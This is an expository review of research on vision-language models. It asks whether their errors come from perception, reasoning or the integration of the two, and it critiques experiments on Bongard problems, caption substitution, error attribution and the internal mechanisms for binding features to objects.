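Beger and colleagues attribute many of the wrong grids to faulty perception. This explanation assumes that a model first perceives a puzzle and then reasons about it. Researchers often divide visual reasoning this way, partly because it suggests what to fix. A model needs better vision if it misreads pictures, and better reasoning if it reads them correctly but draws the wrong conclusion. But the division comes from human psychology, and a VLM may not work in these two stages.

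### How psychologists test whether operations are separate

If two operations are separate, it should be possible to change one without affecting the other. Psychologists call this selective influence. Saul Sternberg used this idea in 1967, in a follow-up to his experiment on checking a test digit against a memorised set. He covered the test digit with a checkerboard pattern, which made it harder to read. Once people had practised, the pattern slowed them by about the same amount however many digits they had memorised. The pattern therefore seemed to affect how people read the test digit, but not how they compared it with the memorised ones.

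Studies of VLMs usually measure accuracy instead of time, and for accuracy, separate stages predict a different pattern. Suppose a model perceives a picture correctly with probability p, then applies the right rule with probability r, and is never right by luck. Its accuracy is p × r. If blurring the pictures lowers only p, accuracy should fall by the same proportion for easy and hard rules:

| | Easy rule (r = 0.9) | Hard rule (r = 0.5) |
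|---|---|---|
| Sharp pictures (p = 0.9) | 81% | 45% |
| Blurred pictures (p = 0.6) | 54% | 30% |

Blurring lowers accuracy by 27 percentage points with the easy rule and 15 with the hard one, but in both cases the model loses a third of its correct answers. Someone who compared only the percentage-point drops might wrongly conclude that blurring had also affected the reasoning.

Another kind of evidence is a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs task A but not task B, and a different injury does the reverse. In the early 1990s, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a patient, D.F., who couldn't report the angle of a slot but could post a card through it. Patients with damage elsewhere in the brain can report the angle but misdirect their hand. D.F.'s case alone could mean that posting a card is the easier task, but together the cases suggest that people use partly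 separate systems to report the angle and to guide the hand.

Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that two abilities depend on separate parts of a system. In 1995, David Plaut damaged different parts of an artificial neural network that had learned to read. Some damage mainly impaired its reading of concrete words and other damage mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, although no part of the network was dedicated to either.

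### Three procedures named after human strategies

Vaishnav and Tammet (2025), in *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs*, tested models on Bongard problems. The solver sees six pictures that follow a rule and six that break it, then decides whether another picture follows the rule. The pictures were photographs, and one of the rules was "a group photo at a wedding reception". The study used three procedures and likened each to a human strategy:

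- In "direct visual rule learning", the model receives all 13 pictures at once, which is supposed to mirror how people grasp the gist of a scene.
- In "deductive rule learning", it first writes a rule based on the 12 examples, then applies the rule to the new picture. This is supposed to mimic deliberate deduction.
- In "componential analysis", it describes each picture separately, then finds and applies the rule using only the descriptions. This is supposed to parallel the way people break a problem into parts.

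| Procedure | GPT-4o, pictures that follow the rule | GPT-4o, pictures that break it | GPT-4o overall | Gemini 2.0 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures at once | 93.6% | 66.4% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Rule first, then new picture | 93.2% | 82.8% | 88.0% | 86.8% |
| Text descriptions only | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.8% | 93.6% |

The extra steps helped GPT-4o only with rejecting near misses, the pictures that break the rule, because it accepted almost all the fitting pictures under every procedure. When it saw all the pictures together, it may have inferred looser rules, such as "people at a party" instead of "a wedding reception". Gemini improved on both kinds of picture.

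Nobody tested people under the three procedures, so the human labels add nothing to these results. The only human score on the first set of problems, 91.0%, comes from the earlier study that introduced them, in which people looked at the photographs. Vaishnav and Tammet still compare it with the models' results on text descriptions and conclude that the best models surpassed people. On a second set of problems, about how people interact with objects, GPT-4o scored 77.3% from descriptions and people scored 91.4%.

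The labels don't describe what the model had to do, either. Even when GPT-4o received all the pictures at once, it had to write an analysis, a rule and a description of the new picture, which is very different from grasping the gist at a glance. The procedures also differ in how many pictures the model handles at a time and how much text it writes, and either difference could explain the higher scores. Campbell and colleagues had already found that GPT-4V did better on analogies when each pair of objects was in a separate image.

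Researchers could test whether the labels fit by putting people through the same procedures. People might well do worse with 13 written descriptions than with 13 photographs, because they would have to keep so much text in mind. If so, the procedure that helped GPT-4o most would be the hardest for people. Vaishnav and Tammet acknowledge that processes inside VLMs may differ significantly from human ones.

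### Giving a model better descriptions

The text procedure does allow a test of selective influence, because researchers can replace the descriptions without changing the model that reasons about them. When Vaishnav and Tammet gave weaker models GPT-4o's descriptions instead of their own, Llama-Vision-11B's accuracy rose from 53.4% to 84.2%, and the 90B version's rose from 55.1% to 91.0%. Phi-4, a language model that can't process images, scored 92.0%. So the weaker models could do the reasoning when they were given good descriptions.

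The researchers also gave the models a rule written by GPT-4o and asked them to check the new picture against it. Llama-Vision-90B scored only 74.2% and the 11B version 68.2%. The smaller model accepted 98.4% of the pictures that fitted the rule but rejected only 38.0% of those that didn't. Giving these models the rule therefore helped them less than giving them descriptions of the pictures, which is good evidence that much of their difficulty was visual.

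However, GPT-4o may also have done part of the reasoning when it described the images. When it mentions a wedding reception, it has already combined the clothes, flowers and tables into the concept the rule is about. The other model then only has to detect that six descriptions share a phrase.

Weng, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Caption This, Reason That*, avoided this problem by having models reason from their own captions. The pictures showed everyday objects in one of four positions, and the questions were about what or where the objects were. The researchers sorted the simpler tasks into perception, attention and memory.

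The "memory" category is based on what a person would have to do. In these tasks, blank or irrelevant pictures come between the object and the question, so a person has to remember the object. A VLM receives all the pictures in one sequence and still has the visual tokens of the first one when it answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results suggest that the extra pictures mattered little. On questions about what an object was, it scored 83.7% in the perception tasks and 78.6% in the memory tasks. On questions about where it was, it scored 44.3% and 42.2%. The type of question affected the scores far more than whether the task was labelled perception or memory.

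When Weng and colleagues replaced the pictures with Qwen's own captions, its accuracy rose by 18.3 percentage points on location tasks but only 3.5 on category tasks. On perception tasks about location, it rose from 44.3% to 73.0%. Qwen could therefore often describe where an object was, but couldn't use that information when answering from the picture. Weng and colleagues conclude that the main problem is integrating visual information into reasoning, rather than seeing or reasoning alone.

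The best evidence for this comes from another condition, in which Qwen received both the pictures and the captions. In tasks where it had to pick out an object by its category and ignore others, it scored 55.9% with pictures alone, 77.9% with captions alone and 54.1% with both. Missing information can't explain the low score with both, because Qwen still had the captions.

But the researchers had told Qwen to include each object's category and location in its captions, so they had already selected the information it would need. The captions also contained errors. With correct captions generated from the task data, Qwen scored 99.3% on the perception tasks about location, 26 points more than with its own captions, so some of its difficulty was in seeing or describing the objects.

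### Right answers after wrong descriptions

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had models describe a picture puzzle and solve it in the same response. They used 209 puzzles from their benchmark that can be described without giving away the answer. One sequence in the benchmark shows a frog egg, a tadpole and a tadpole with legs, and the next picture should be an adult frog. GPT-5.2 judged each description against one that people had checked.

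The three strongest models still got about 9% to 12% of the puzzles wrong after describing them correctly. This seems to show how often reasoning fails when perception succeeds. But the published percentages also imply how often each model was right after a description that GPT-5.2 had judged inadequate:

| Model | Correct answers after an adequate description | Correct answers after an inadequate description |
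|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

When GPT-4o's description was inadequate, its answer was nearly always wrong. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the quality of the description made almost no difference to accuracy. These two models may have detected details that their descriptions left out, or GPT-5.2 may have graded some descriptions too harshly.

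Harsh judging can't explain all of it. People disagreed with GPT-5.2 about roughly 13 of Claude's 209 descriptions. Even if GPT-5.2 had wrongly rejected all 13, and Claude had solved all 13 of those puzzles, Claude would still have solved 14 of the other 17 puzzles.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that the "inadequate" label is unreliable and that the description isn't necessarily a step towards the answer, because reasoning models can work on a puzzle before they describe it. The second problem also affects how to read the 9% to 12%. If Claude didn't solve the puzzles from its descriptions, a wrong answer after an adequate description doesn't show that it reasoned badly from that description.

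In a separate test, the researchers gave three of the models a verified description along with the picture. On sequence puzzles, accuracy rose by 41.7 percentage points for LLaVA and 28.4 for Qwen, but only 3.3 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o still got about 10% to 17% of the puzzles wrong, depending on the type. These errors are better evidence of a problem beyond perception, because the input contained the necessary information. However, Weng and colleagues' results suggest that a model may use text poorly when it also has the picture.

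The method works only for puzzles that can be turned into words. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues had to leave out their rotation and 3D puzzles, since written descriptions would have lost too much detail or revealed the transformation. Those are the puzzles where it would be most useful to know whether a model sees badly or reasons badly.

### Recognising an object and recalling a fact

Some questions about an image require knowledge that isn't in it, such as where an insect is native to. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) uses a series of tests, which it calls an attribution tree, to sort the errors four open VLMs made on such questions.

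They first checked whether the model recognised the subject, for example by asking "Is this a Pale Tussock Moth?" and repeating the question with three wrong names. The model passed if it said "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others. If it passed but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the correct name included. The table shows the resulting labels and how common each was across the four models.

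| Recognises the subject | Answers correctly when given the name | Label | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not considered | Unknown entity | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Yes | Yes | Unrecallable fact | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Yes | No | Unknown fact | 51–64% | 37–38% |

Another label, "visual-evidence failure", covers pictures that the researchers degraded until the model no longer recognised the subject. The shares in the table exclude these pictures, and the remaining questions are those the models got right.

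"Unrecallable fact" is the most interesting label because in these errors the model could confirm what the picture showed and had learned the relevant fact, but didn't connect the two.

Some of these errors may be failures of recognition, because confirming a name is easier than coming up with it. The wrong names were also chosen at random from the same broad group, such as mammals, so a model that can tell a bear from a mouse might pass the test without knowing which species of bear it sees. It would then fail the original question but answer correctly once given the name, and its error would be labeled "unrecallable fact".

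Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues acknowledge that a model may recognise something too coarsely to answer the question. They also say that their labels are not causal ground truth and that not every error has a single source. The labels can still be useful. When a program predicted the label from the model's internal states and applied a matching remedy, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. But this is weak evidence that the labels identify the causes, because in many of the remedies GPT-5 named the subject or supplied relevant facts, which could help with almost any error.

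### Combining simple judgments

Models may also fail when they have to combine judgments they can make separately. *From Perception to Integration* (Xu, Tiwari and Zhang, 2026) tested four open models on four simple tasks: naming the colour of a marked shape, choosing the side with more dots, locating one object relative to another, and identifying a partly hidden shape. Without reasoning tokens, the models averaged between 87.2% and 91.4% across these tasks.

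In the combined task, models had to pick which side of a picture had more red circles among partly hidden red and blue shapes. Average accuracy was 58.6% without reasoning and 75.5% with it, compared with 50% for guessing.

Part of this drop is expected, because a model that must make several judgments has more chances to go wrong. If a model had to make each of the four judgments once and guessed whenever one failed, the separate accuracies would predict about 80% on the combined task. The measured accuracy is much lower, at 58.6%, so Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty combining the judgments.

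But the combined task also requires many more judgments, at least 16 per picture, because each side has 8 to 12 shapes. The models identified a single hidden shape about 78% of the time, and at that rate they would get all 16 right in about 2% of pictures. They can still choose the correct side without doing so, since some mistakes cancel out. Still, a fairer comparison would use the same crowded pictures and ask only about the colours or only about the shapes.

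The two pictures in each pair had the same shapes in the same places, but different shapes were red, so the correct side changed. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B got exactly one picture right in 90 of the 100 pairs, which means it chose the same side for both pictures in those pairs. It named the colour of a single marked shape correctly 98.6% of the time, so it could bind colour to shape for one object, but it didn't use this information when the question involved many objects.

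Reasoning raised the share of pairs with two correct answers from 21.0% to 61.8% on average. This gain could come from better perception as well as better reasoning, because a model can keep drawing on the visual tokens and go through the shapes one at a time while it generates reasoning tokens.

### Ten years of errors and clinical tests

Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted models' errors on 100 film scenes and 100 ordinary photographs into more than two types. The four older models made many mistakes on the film scenes. One from 2017 missed a flashlight and mistook a doorway for a mirror. The five newer models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made very few errors of most types. The newer models did about as well on another 100 pictures that had never been online, so they probably hadn't just memorised descriptions of the films.

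For the newer models, the researchers classified errors partly by asking follow-up questions. If a description left out an object but the model named it correctly when asked, they classed the omission as a failure of scene understanding. But a question about what the person next to a wall is holding tells the model where to look, so a model that overlooked the object at first would get the same label as one that saw it and left it out. Leaving it out may not have been a mistake, because the original prompt asked for one sentence without unnecessary objects.

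The main remaining type of error, relying on different parts of a picture than people do, also rests on little data per picture, since Murlidaran and Eckstein based each comparison on only three covered regions. A correlation based on three points can vary greatly by chance, so some of these errors may be noise. This type of error also mattered least for the quality of the description. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, descriptions with this error averaged 0.56, compared with 0.71 for those without any error and about 0.41 for those with a missed or misidentified object.

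Tests designed for people with brain injuries can also separate visual abilities. Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025), in *Visual language models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*, gave three leading models 51 tests from six clinical and experimental batteries. The models recognised objects well. But they scored poorly on many tests of low- and mid-level vision (which in people handles properties such as orientation and occlusion), with deficits that would be clinically significant in a person.

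In a patient, low scores like these would suggest damage to an early stage of vision, which would normally make objects harder to recognise too. The models could still recognise objects, so their object recognition may not depend on the abilities that these tests measure in people. However, this is only a single dissociation, which could also arise if the models had far more training in naming objects than in judging the orientation of lines. Calling the result a "deficit" also compares the models with a damaged human visual system, although they never had an intact one.

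### When seeing and thinking depend on each other

Estimates of how many errors come from perception and how many from reasoning often depend on how researchers sort the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text and symbols. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam classes it as colour identification, but a solver also has to read the words, find the right letters and keep them in order. Models often fail such questions, but the failure rate doesn't show which of these steps went wrong.

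The top five models all solved every family of related questions at least once in four tries, but on average they solved 85.8% of the families on all four. An image encoder normally produces the same visual tokens for the same picture. So if a model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about one picture, and isn't just guessing, the encoder must have kept the information the model needs, and the error arises later, even if the question is about perception.

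The choice of categories also affects the result. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 5% to reasoning and 41% to "latent inference". Latent inference falls between the other two and covers things that a picture implies but doesn't show, such as a hidden quantity or a person's motive. With only two categories, reasoning would account for anything from 5% to 46% of the errors, depending on how many of these cases were counted as reasoning.

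*HumanSightBench* takes the opposite approach and tries to keep everything except perception simple. Its 2,876 questions are easy for people, unambiguous and hard to answer from text or general knowledge alone. A model is therefore less likely to fail because it misunderstood the task. But some questions involve counting or visual tracking, which can take several steps even when the instructions are clear.

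Errors in reading an image can also cause errors in later reasoning, as *Lost in Perception* (2026) found in physics and geometry problems with diagrams. With verified captions, models solved many of the problems they had failed, but not all. The paper attributes the remaining failures to reasoning.

That inference works only if each error has one cause. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and researchers try one of two remedies, a better description or more reasoning. They attribute the errors it fixes to the corresponding stage and the rest to the other stage. The table shows how the labels would depend on their choice of remedy.

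| What would fix the error | Errors | Label if they try a better description | Label if they try more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a better description | 20 | Perception | Perception |
| Only more reasoning | 10 | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Either one | 50 | Perception | Reasoning |
| Only both together | 20 | Reasoning | Perception |
| **Total attributed to perception** | | **70** | **40** |

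The same errors would therefore look mostly perceptual in one study and mostly due to reasoning in another. The split is less informative about the model when more of the errors could be fixed by either remedy or require both.

Some real errors are just as hard to classify. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues let o3 use tools to crop and rotate pictures and run code, its accuracy on rotation puzzles with real-world objects rose from 40.2% to 91.8%. The tools could have made up for poor perception of tilted objects or for an inability to work out how a rotation would change them. The same ambiguity applies to the rotated characters in the study by Budny and colleagues.

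People don't always see first and think afterwards either. Someone looking at a well-known picture of black and white patches may see nothing in it until they learn that it contains a Dalmatian, and then see the dog at once. In a Bongard problem, a person who suspects that the rule is about weddings can go back and look for a cake or a bouquet. A model that has to describe each picture in advance can't do this, because the descriptions are written before it is clear which details will matter.

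To test whether a VLM has separate stages, researchers could vary the quality of the pictures and the difficulty of the rule in the same experiment. If blurring removed the same proportion of correct answers at every level of difficulty, after correcting for guesses, that would support separate stages. If it removed a larger proportion when the rule was hard, the model's perception and reasoning would probably depend on each other. Finding out how would require causal interventions on the model's internal states.

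## What has been found inside the models

Researchers can record the internal states of an open model while it answers a question, or change those states and see how this affects the answer. These methods give them three kinds of evidence about the model's strategy.

The weakest kind of finding is that information can be read out of a model's internal state. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property of the picture from the model's vectors. If the probe works on new pictures, the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it. With the five-legged dogs, for example, the image encoders had kept the number of legs, but VLMs still tended to answer four.

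A hypothesis has stronger support if the vectors have the structure it predicts. In representational similarity analysis, researchers measure how similar the vectors for different pictures are, then correlate these similarities with the predicted ones. For example, if the vectors encode an object's location, those for any two objects in the same place should be similar, whatever the objects' colours. The grouping of grid puzzles by operation is evidence of this kind, though it is still only a correlation.

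Causal intervention provides the strongest evidence, as long as the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, because simply damaging a model's internal state often changes its answer but seldom to the predicted one.

### Codes for an object's position

*Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) used the two stronger kinds of evidence to study binding in seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received an image of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that left out one of them. For an image of an orange triangle and a purple triangle, the caption might be "There is an orange triangle and a", which the model should continue with "purple triangle".

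Each layer of a language model has several attention operations, called heads, that run in parallel. A head compares a vector for the token it is updating (the query) with vectors for other tokens (the keys), and copies the most information from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Assouel and colleagues found three groups of heads that pass on a code for an object's position, which they call a position ID.

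| Heads | What they do | Layers in Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| ID retrieval | Find the position of an object named in the caption | 12–16 |
| ID selection | Work out the position of the missing object | 18–19 |
| Feature retrieval | Use that position to fetch the object's colour and shape from the visual tokens | 20–27 |

The similarity analysis supported this sequence. At the last word of the caption, Qwen2-VL's vectors mainly reflected the missing object's position in layers 18 to 21, and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26.

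To test for causation, the researchers used a second picture in which the two triangles had swapped places. Suppose the purple triangle is on the right in the first picture and on the left in the second. The researchers copied the output of an ID selection head from the model's run on the second picture into its run on the first. If the head carries a position, the copied output encodes "left". The orange triangle is on the left in the first picture, so the model should be more likely to repeat "orange". If the head carries the colour, the answer would still be "purple".

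They scored each head by how far it moved the model towards the predicted answer:

score = (lead of "orange" over "purple" after the change) − (lead of "orange" over "purple" before it).

Each lead is the difference between the raw scores that the model gives to two possible next words. If "orange" trails "purple" by 4 points before the change and by 1 point after it, the head scores 3, even though the model still answers "purple". A high-scoring head therefore matters to the answer but doesn't necessarily control it by itself.

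The researchers then changed many heads at once, using computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. They averaged the heads' outputs to get a vector for each position, subtracted the vector for one animal's position and added the other's. With the best settings they tried, every model gave the predicted answer more than 79% of the time for every group of heads. However, the predicted answer was the animal already named in the caption, which a disrupted model might repeat anyway.

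An earlier version of the paper, by Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), includes a test without this problem. The researchers showed Qwen2-VL-7B four objects and asked it to name the colour of one. When they swapped that object's position code with another object's by changing their keys, the model named the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time. The swap was much less effective in earlier layers.

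Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found the same order of events with a different question. They showed Qwen2-VL-7B three squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on one side of another. They then replaced the model's state at the last word with the state from a second run, in which the squares had other colours and the right answer was the third square, which was black. Replacing the state in layers up to 19 had no effect. In layers 20 to 22, it changed the answer to the colour of the third square in the original picture. From layer 23 on, it changed the answer to "black". So the model first identifies which square to report and then retrieves its colour.

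Position codes also carry over between tasks. Assouel and colleagues estimated them from the caption task and added them while models answered questions about, for example, the colour of the object below another one. This improved accuracy in the five models that had room to improve. In the Qwen models, the codes mostly depended on an object's place relative to the other objects rather than its place in the picture. This distinction was less clear in the LLaVA models.

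### Do faulty position codes cause binding errors?

Campbell and colleagues found that VLMs make more errors when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues later found that position codes are also less distinct in such pictures. To test whether this causes the errors, they took distinct codes from pictures whose objects had different colours and shapes, and inserted them into the model while it described pictures whose objects shared features.

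| Model | Accuracy, distinct objects | Accuracy, shared features | Accuracy, shared features with inserted codes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

Assouel and colleagues conclude that position code failures are responsible for binding errors. Their experiment shows that these failures cause some of the errors, but half or more of the gap remained in every model. Even though the inserted code also revealed the missing object's location, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still got 38% of the pictures wrong. Either the new code only partly replaced the old one, or many errors arise later, when the model retrieves the features.

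The researchers also switched off heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B while it counted objects. Its accuracy fell to zero without the 250 heads most involved in binding, but stayed close to 70% without the 500 least involved. This is weaker evidence about counting, because the researchers prompted the model to list every object first. Switching off those 250 heads, a tenth of the total and chosen for their importance in describing objects, could have ruined the list.

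### Visual indexes and object files

Assouel and colleagues compare position codes to visual indexes, an idea from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. In his theory, the visual system attaches a few pointers to objects. A pointer lets other mental processes refer to an object and check its features, but doesn't itself describe the object. The best-known evidence comes from tracking experiments, in which people see a group of identical dots, a few of which flash before all the dots move around at random. People can usually keep track of about four of the dots that flashed. Since the dots look the same and all move, people can't do this by appearance or by remembering where the dots were.

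In 1992, Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed a related idea, the object file, which is a temporary record that collects an object's features and stays with the object as it moves. In one of their experiments, letters appeared briefly inside two frames, the frames moved, and then a letter appeared in one of them. People named this letter faster if the same frame had contained it before.

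Like visual indexes, position codes refer to objects without describing them, since the same codes work for objects with different colours and shapes. The model also uses them to look up features, as a visual index would be used. But a position code seems to belong to a place in the arrangement rather than to an object, as a visual index does. The experiment with the two triangles relied on the assumption that triangles that swapped places would also swap codes.

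However, the two pictures were separate inputs rather than frames of a video. None of these experiments tested whether a code follows a moving object, which is mainly what visual indexes and object files are supposed to explain. They didn't test for a limit of about four objects either. In the 2025 version, Qwen2-VL-7B correctly described the missing object in 79% of displays with 16 distinct objects. That doesn't suggest such a limit, although people could do the same task by checking the objects in turn.

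The resemblance may also have little to do with vision. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found attention heads in text-only models that convert words into abstract variables and back. Networks that have to keep several things apart may commonly use pointers of some kind.

### Why objects with shared features interfere

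In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reuse the same code for every green object, a central assumption of the binding account. They showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B single letters in 16 combinations of colour and shape, and averaged the vectors for each combination over 81 positions.

If the model reuses its codes for colors and shapes across objects, a green T should be somewhat similar to a green L and a red T, and less similar to a red L. If it has a separate code for each combination, all three should be equally different from the green T. The similarities measured in the model correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

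The two patterns resemble each other because each combination is most similar to itself in both. If objects with one feature in common count as half similar, the patterns have a correlation of 0.63. A model that used only shared features would therefore correlate at about 0.63 with the separate-code pattern, so the observed 0.63 doesn't mean that the model also uses separate codes to some extent. The shared-feature pattern also fitted better in LLaVA-1.5-7B (0.83 against 0.56) and Gemma 3 12B (0.62 against 0.46), though less closely.

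Haputhanthri and colleagues then gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a search display with one target and 49 distractors. About a third of the distractors shared the target's colour, a third its shape and a third neither. The model's attention went mainly to distractors that shared a feature with the target. The researchers take this to confirm that binding errors come from attention to similar objects.

But attention to similar distractors isn't necessarily a fault, since according to Guided Search, people direct their attention in much the same way. The errors would then come from the model's failure to tell the target from the other candidates. To show that misplaced attention causes the errors, the researchers would have to redirect it and see whether the errors disappear. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) look for the cause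 of such errors in the "concept vectors" that represent visual concepts inside Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models.

### Swapping attention between objects

Haputhanthri and colleagues made such a change in Molmo-7B, an open model trained to count by pointing. Molmo writes the coordinates of each object in turn before it gives a total. Its training rewarded correct text and didn't specify where its attention should go.

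As Molmo wrote each pair of coordinates, its attention peaked near the corresponding object. The match was closest in layer 19. The calculation included only attention weights at least 90% as large as the highest one, so it shows where attention peaked, but not whether the model also attended to other parts of the image.

The researchers then replaced the attention map for one object (the weights on all the visual tokens) with the map for a second object. This made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates, and the effect was again strongest in layer 19. They call the heads with the largest effect in that layer "search heads". Qwen2.5-VL-7B has similar heads, and its performance dropped substantially when the researchers stopped a few of them from attending to the image. Blocking randomly chosen heads had little effect.

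The swaps also showed how Molmo moves from one object to the next. The table applies the reported results to an example in which Molmo would normally point at ten objects in order from 1 to 10.

| Change | Objects the model points at |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Map for object 6 inserted at step 3 | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| Map for object 3 inserted at step 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
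| Both | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 3, then on from object 8 |

Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that the model keeps a record of the objects it has counted. But a simpler rule, continuing from the farthest object reached so far, would produce the same results. With a full record, the model could have gone back for objects 3, 4 and 5 after skipping them, but it didn't. The record may not be internal either, because the text the model has already written contains the coordinates of every earlier object.

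### What training to point changed

Haputhanthri and colleagues tested whether pointing prevents binding errors by training copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two ways. One copy learned to answer directly, and the other learned to point by writing each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. In the search task, both trained on displays with at most one target among 50 objects, and both were almost perfect on new displays with one target. Only the pointing model still did well on displays with more targets, which should be easier.

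The researchers infer that the direct model had learned regularities in the training displays instead of how to search. That is plausible, but the binding account does not easily explain how the model could detect a single target among 49 distractors without going through them one by one, even when the combination of colour and shape was new.

In the counting task, the models were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and then tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing model did well, while the direct model's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. This failure may have little to do with binding, because the direct model had never been trained to answer with a number above ten. The pointing model had an advantage because it numbered its coordinates and could copy the last number as its total.

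Numbering doesn't explain the whole benefit. Another copy of the model wrote the same numbered list with dots in place of the coordinates and did worse, as did a copy that described each object before giving its location. Writing the location immediately before the description worked best, as expected if pointing directs the model's attention to the object it is about to describe. After training, the model also attended much less to distractors and more to the target.

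The paper concludes from tests on simple coloured shapes and letters that learning to point eliminates binding errors. On photographs, the pointing model handled larger numbers of objects better than the other model did, but both performed poorly even with numbers of objects they had seen in training.

Training also seems to have strengthened the model's existing tendency to move its attention from object to object. Given the same instructions, the untrained model did this less precisely and counted very poorly. The fixed order was not essential. A copy trained to point at objects in random order counted less well than the best model, but swapping its attention maps did little harm.

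### Spatial order in the background

The studies by Assouel and colleagues and by Haputhanthri and colleagues focus on the language model. Cui and colleagues asked where the information about position comes from, using five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. They trained probes to tell from an object's visual tokens whether it was first, second or third in a row, and the probes did this almost perfectly. When applied to the empty background, the probes gave the tokens above and below an object the same position as the object, so their predictions divided the picture into vertical strips.

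They then exchanged the tokens of the left and right squares, without changing the colours. If the tokens carry the order, a model asked for the colour on the left should now give the one on the right. Exchanging only the tokens that covered the squares didn't reliably change the answer. Exchanging the tokens for the whole strips did, even when this was done before the tokens entered the language model. The strips cover much more of the picture than the squares, so a larger effect is unsurprising, but damage alone would not have produced the predicted colour so consistently.

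The language model can also compute the order of the squares. Cui and colleagues removed the image encoder's information about order by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square in the middle of an otherwise empty picture, and the background tokens with those of an empty picture. Accuracy fell substantially but stayed above chance. In this condition, exchanging only the squares' tokens did change the answer, in layers 11 to 20. The image encoder is therefore the main source of spatial order in these models, with the language model as a backup.

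Strengthening the order information helped with photographs too. When the researchers added the directions found by their probes to every visual token, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy on questions about left, right, above and below rose from 60% to 82%. Adding random directions raised it only to 65%.

These results seem to conflict with Assouel and colleagues' finding that changing only an object's own tokens is enough to redirect the model, but the two groups made different changes and asked different questions. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in the late layers, where the model retrieves features, and their question named the object's shape. Cui and colleagues replaced the tokens' whole state and asked where an object was relative to another. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same question.

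An object's own tokens also matter most when a model draws a box around it. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, replaced the tokens covering an object with an average token, and InternVL3.5-8B's score fell from 72.6% to 11.3%. Replacing a similar number of random tokens had little effect. When they copied some of the object's tokens into the area around it, the predicted box grew to match. The model needs the tokens covering an object to find its edges, but it can tell left from right using a rough signal spread over the background.

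### Training can change how a model binds

How a model binds also depends on its training data. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small network on text such as "red circle, green triangle", followed by "the circle is item A, the triangle is item B". The network then had to give the item that goes with "red". It could do this by position, because "red" and "circle" both belong to the first pair. It could also use content, copying "red" into the vector for "circle" and looking for that colour later.

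Interventions showed that the network trained on text relied almost entirely on position. Its accuracy was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes, the longest in its training, but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. The researchers then continued training it on pictures of the shapes, where an object's location is unrelated to the answer. The network switched to binding by content and kept doing so when text was reintroduced. Its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

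Pictures take up many tokens, so training on them had also exposed the network to longer inputs. Buzeta and colleagues checked whether this explained the gain by adding filler tokens to the text instead of using pictures. Accuracy rose to 57.5%, but the network still bound mainly by position. Among networks trained on pictures, some used colour and others shape to find the item, depending on the image encoder and the random numbers at the start of training.

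Published models show a similar but smaller shift. On a text task, the ratio of content-based to positional binding was 1.82 in Qwen 3 and 2.46 in its vision-language version. For Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5, the ratio was less than 10% higher in the vision-language version. This comparison is less conclusive than the one with the small network, because the vision-language versions may differ from the originals in ways other than having been trained on pictures.

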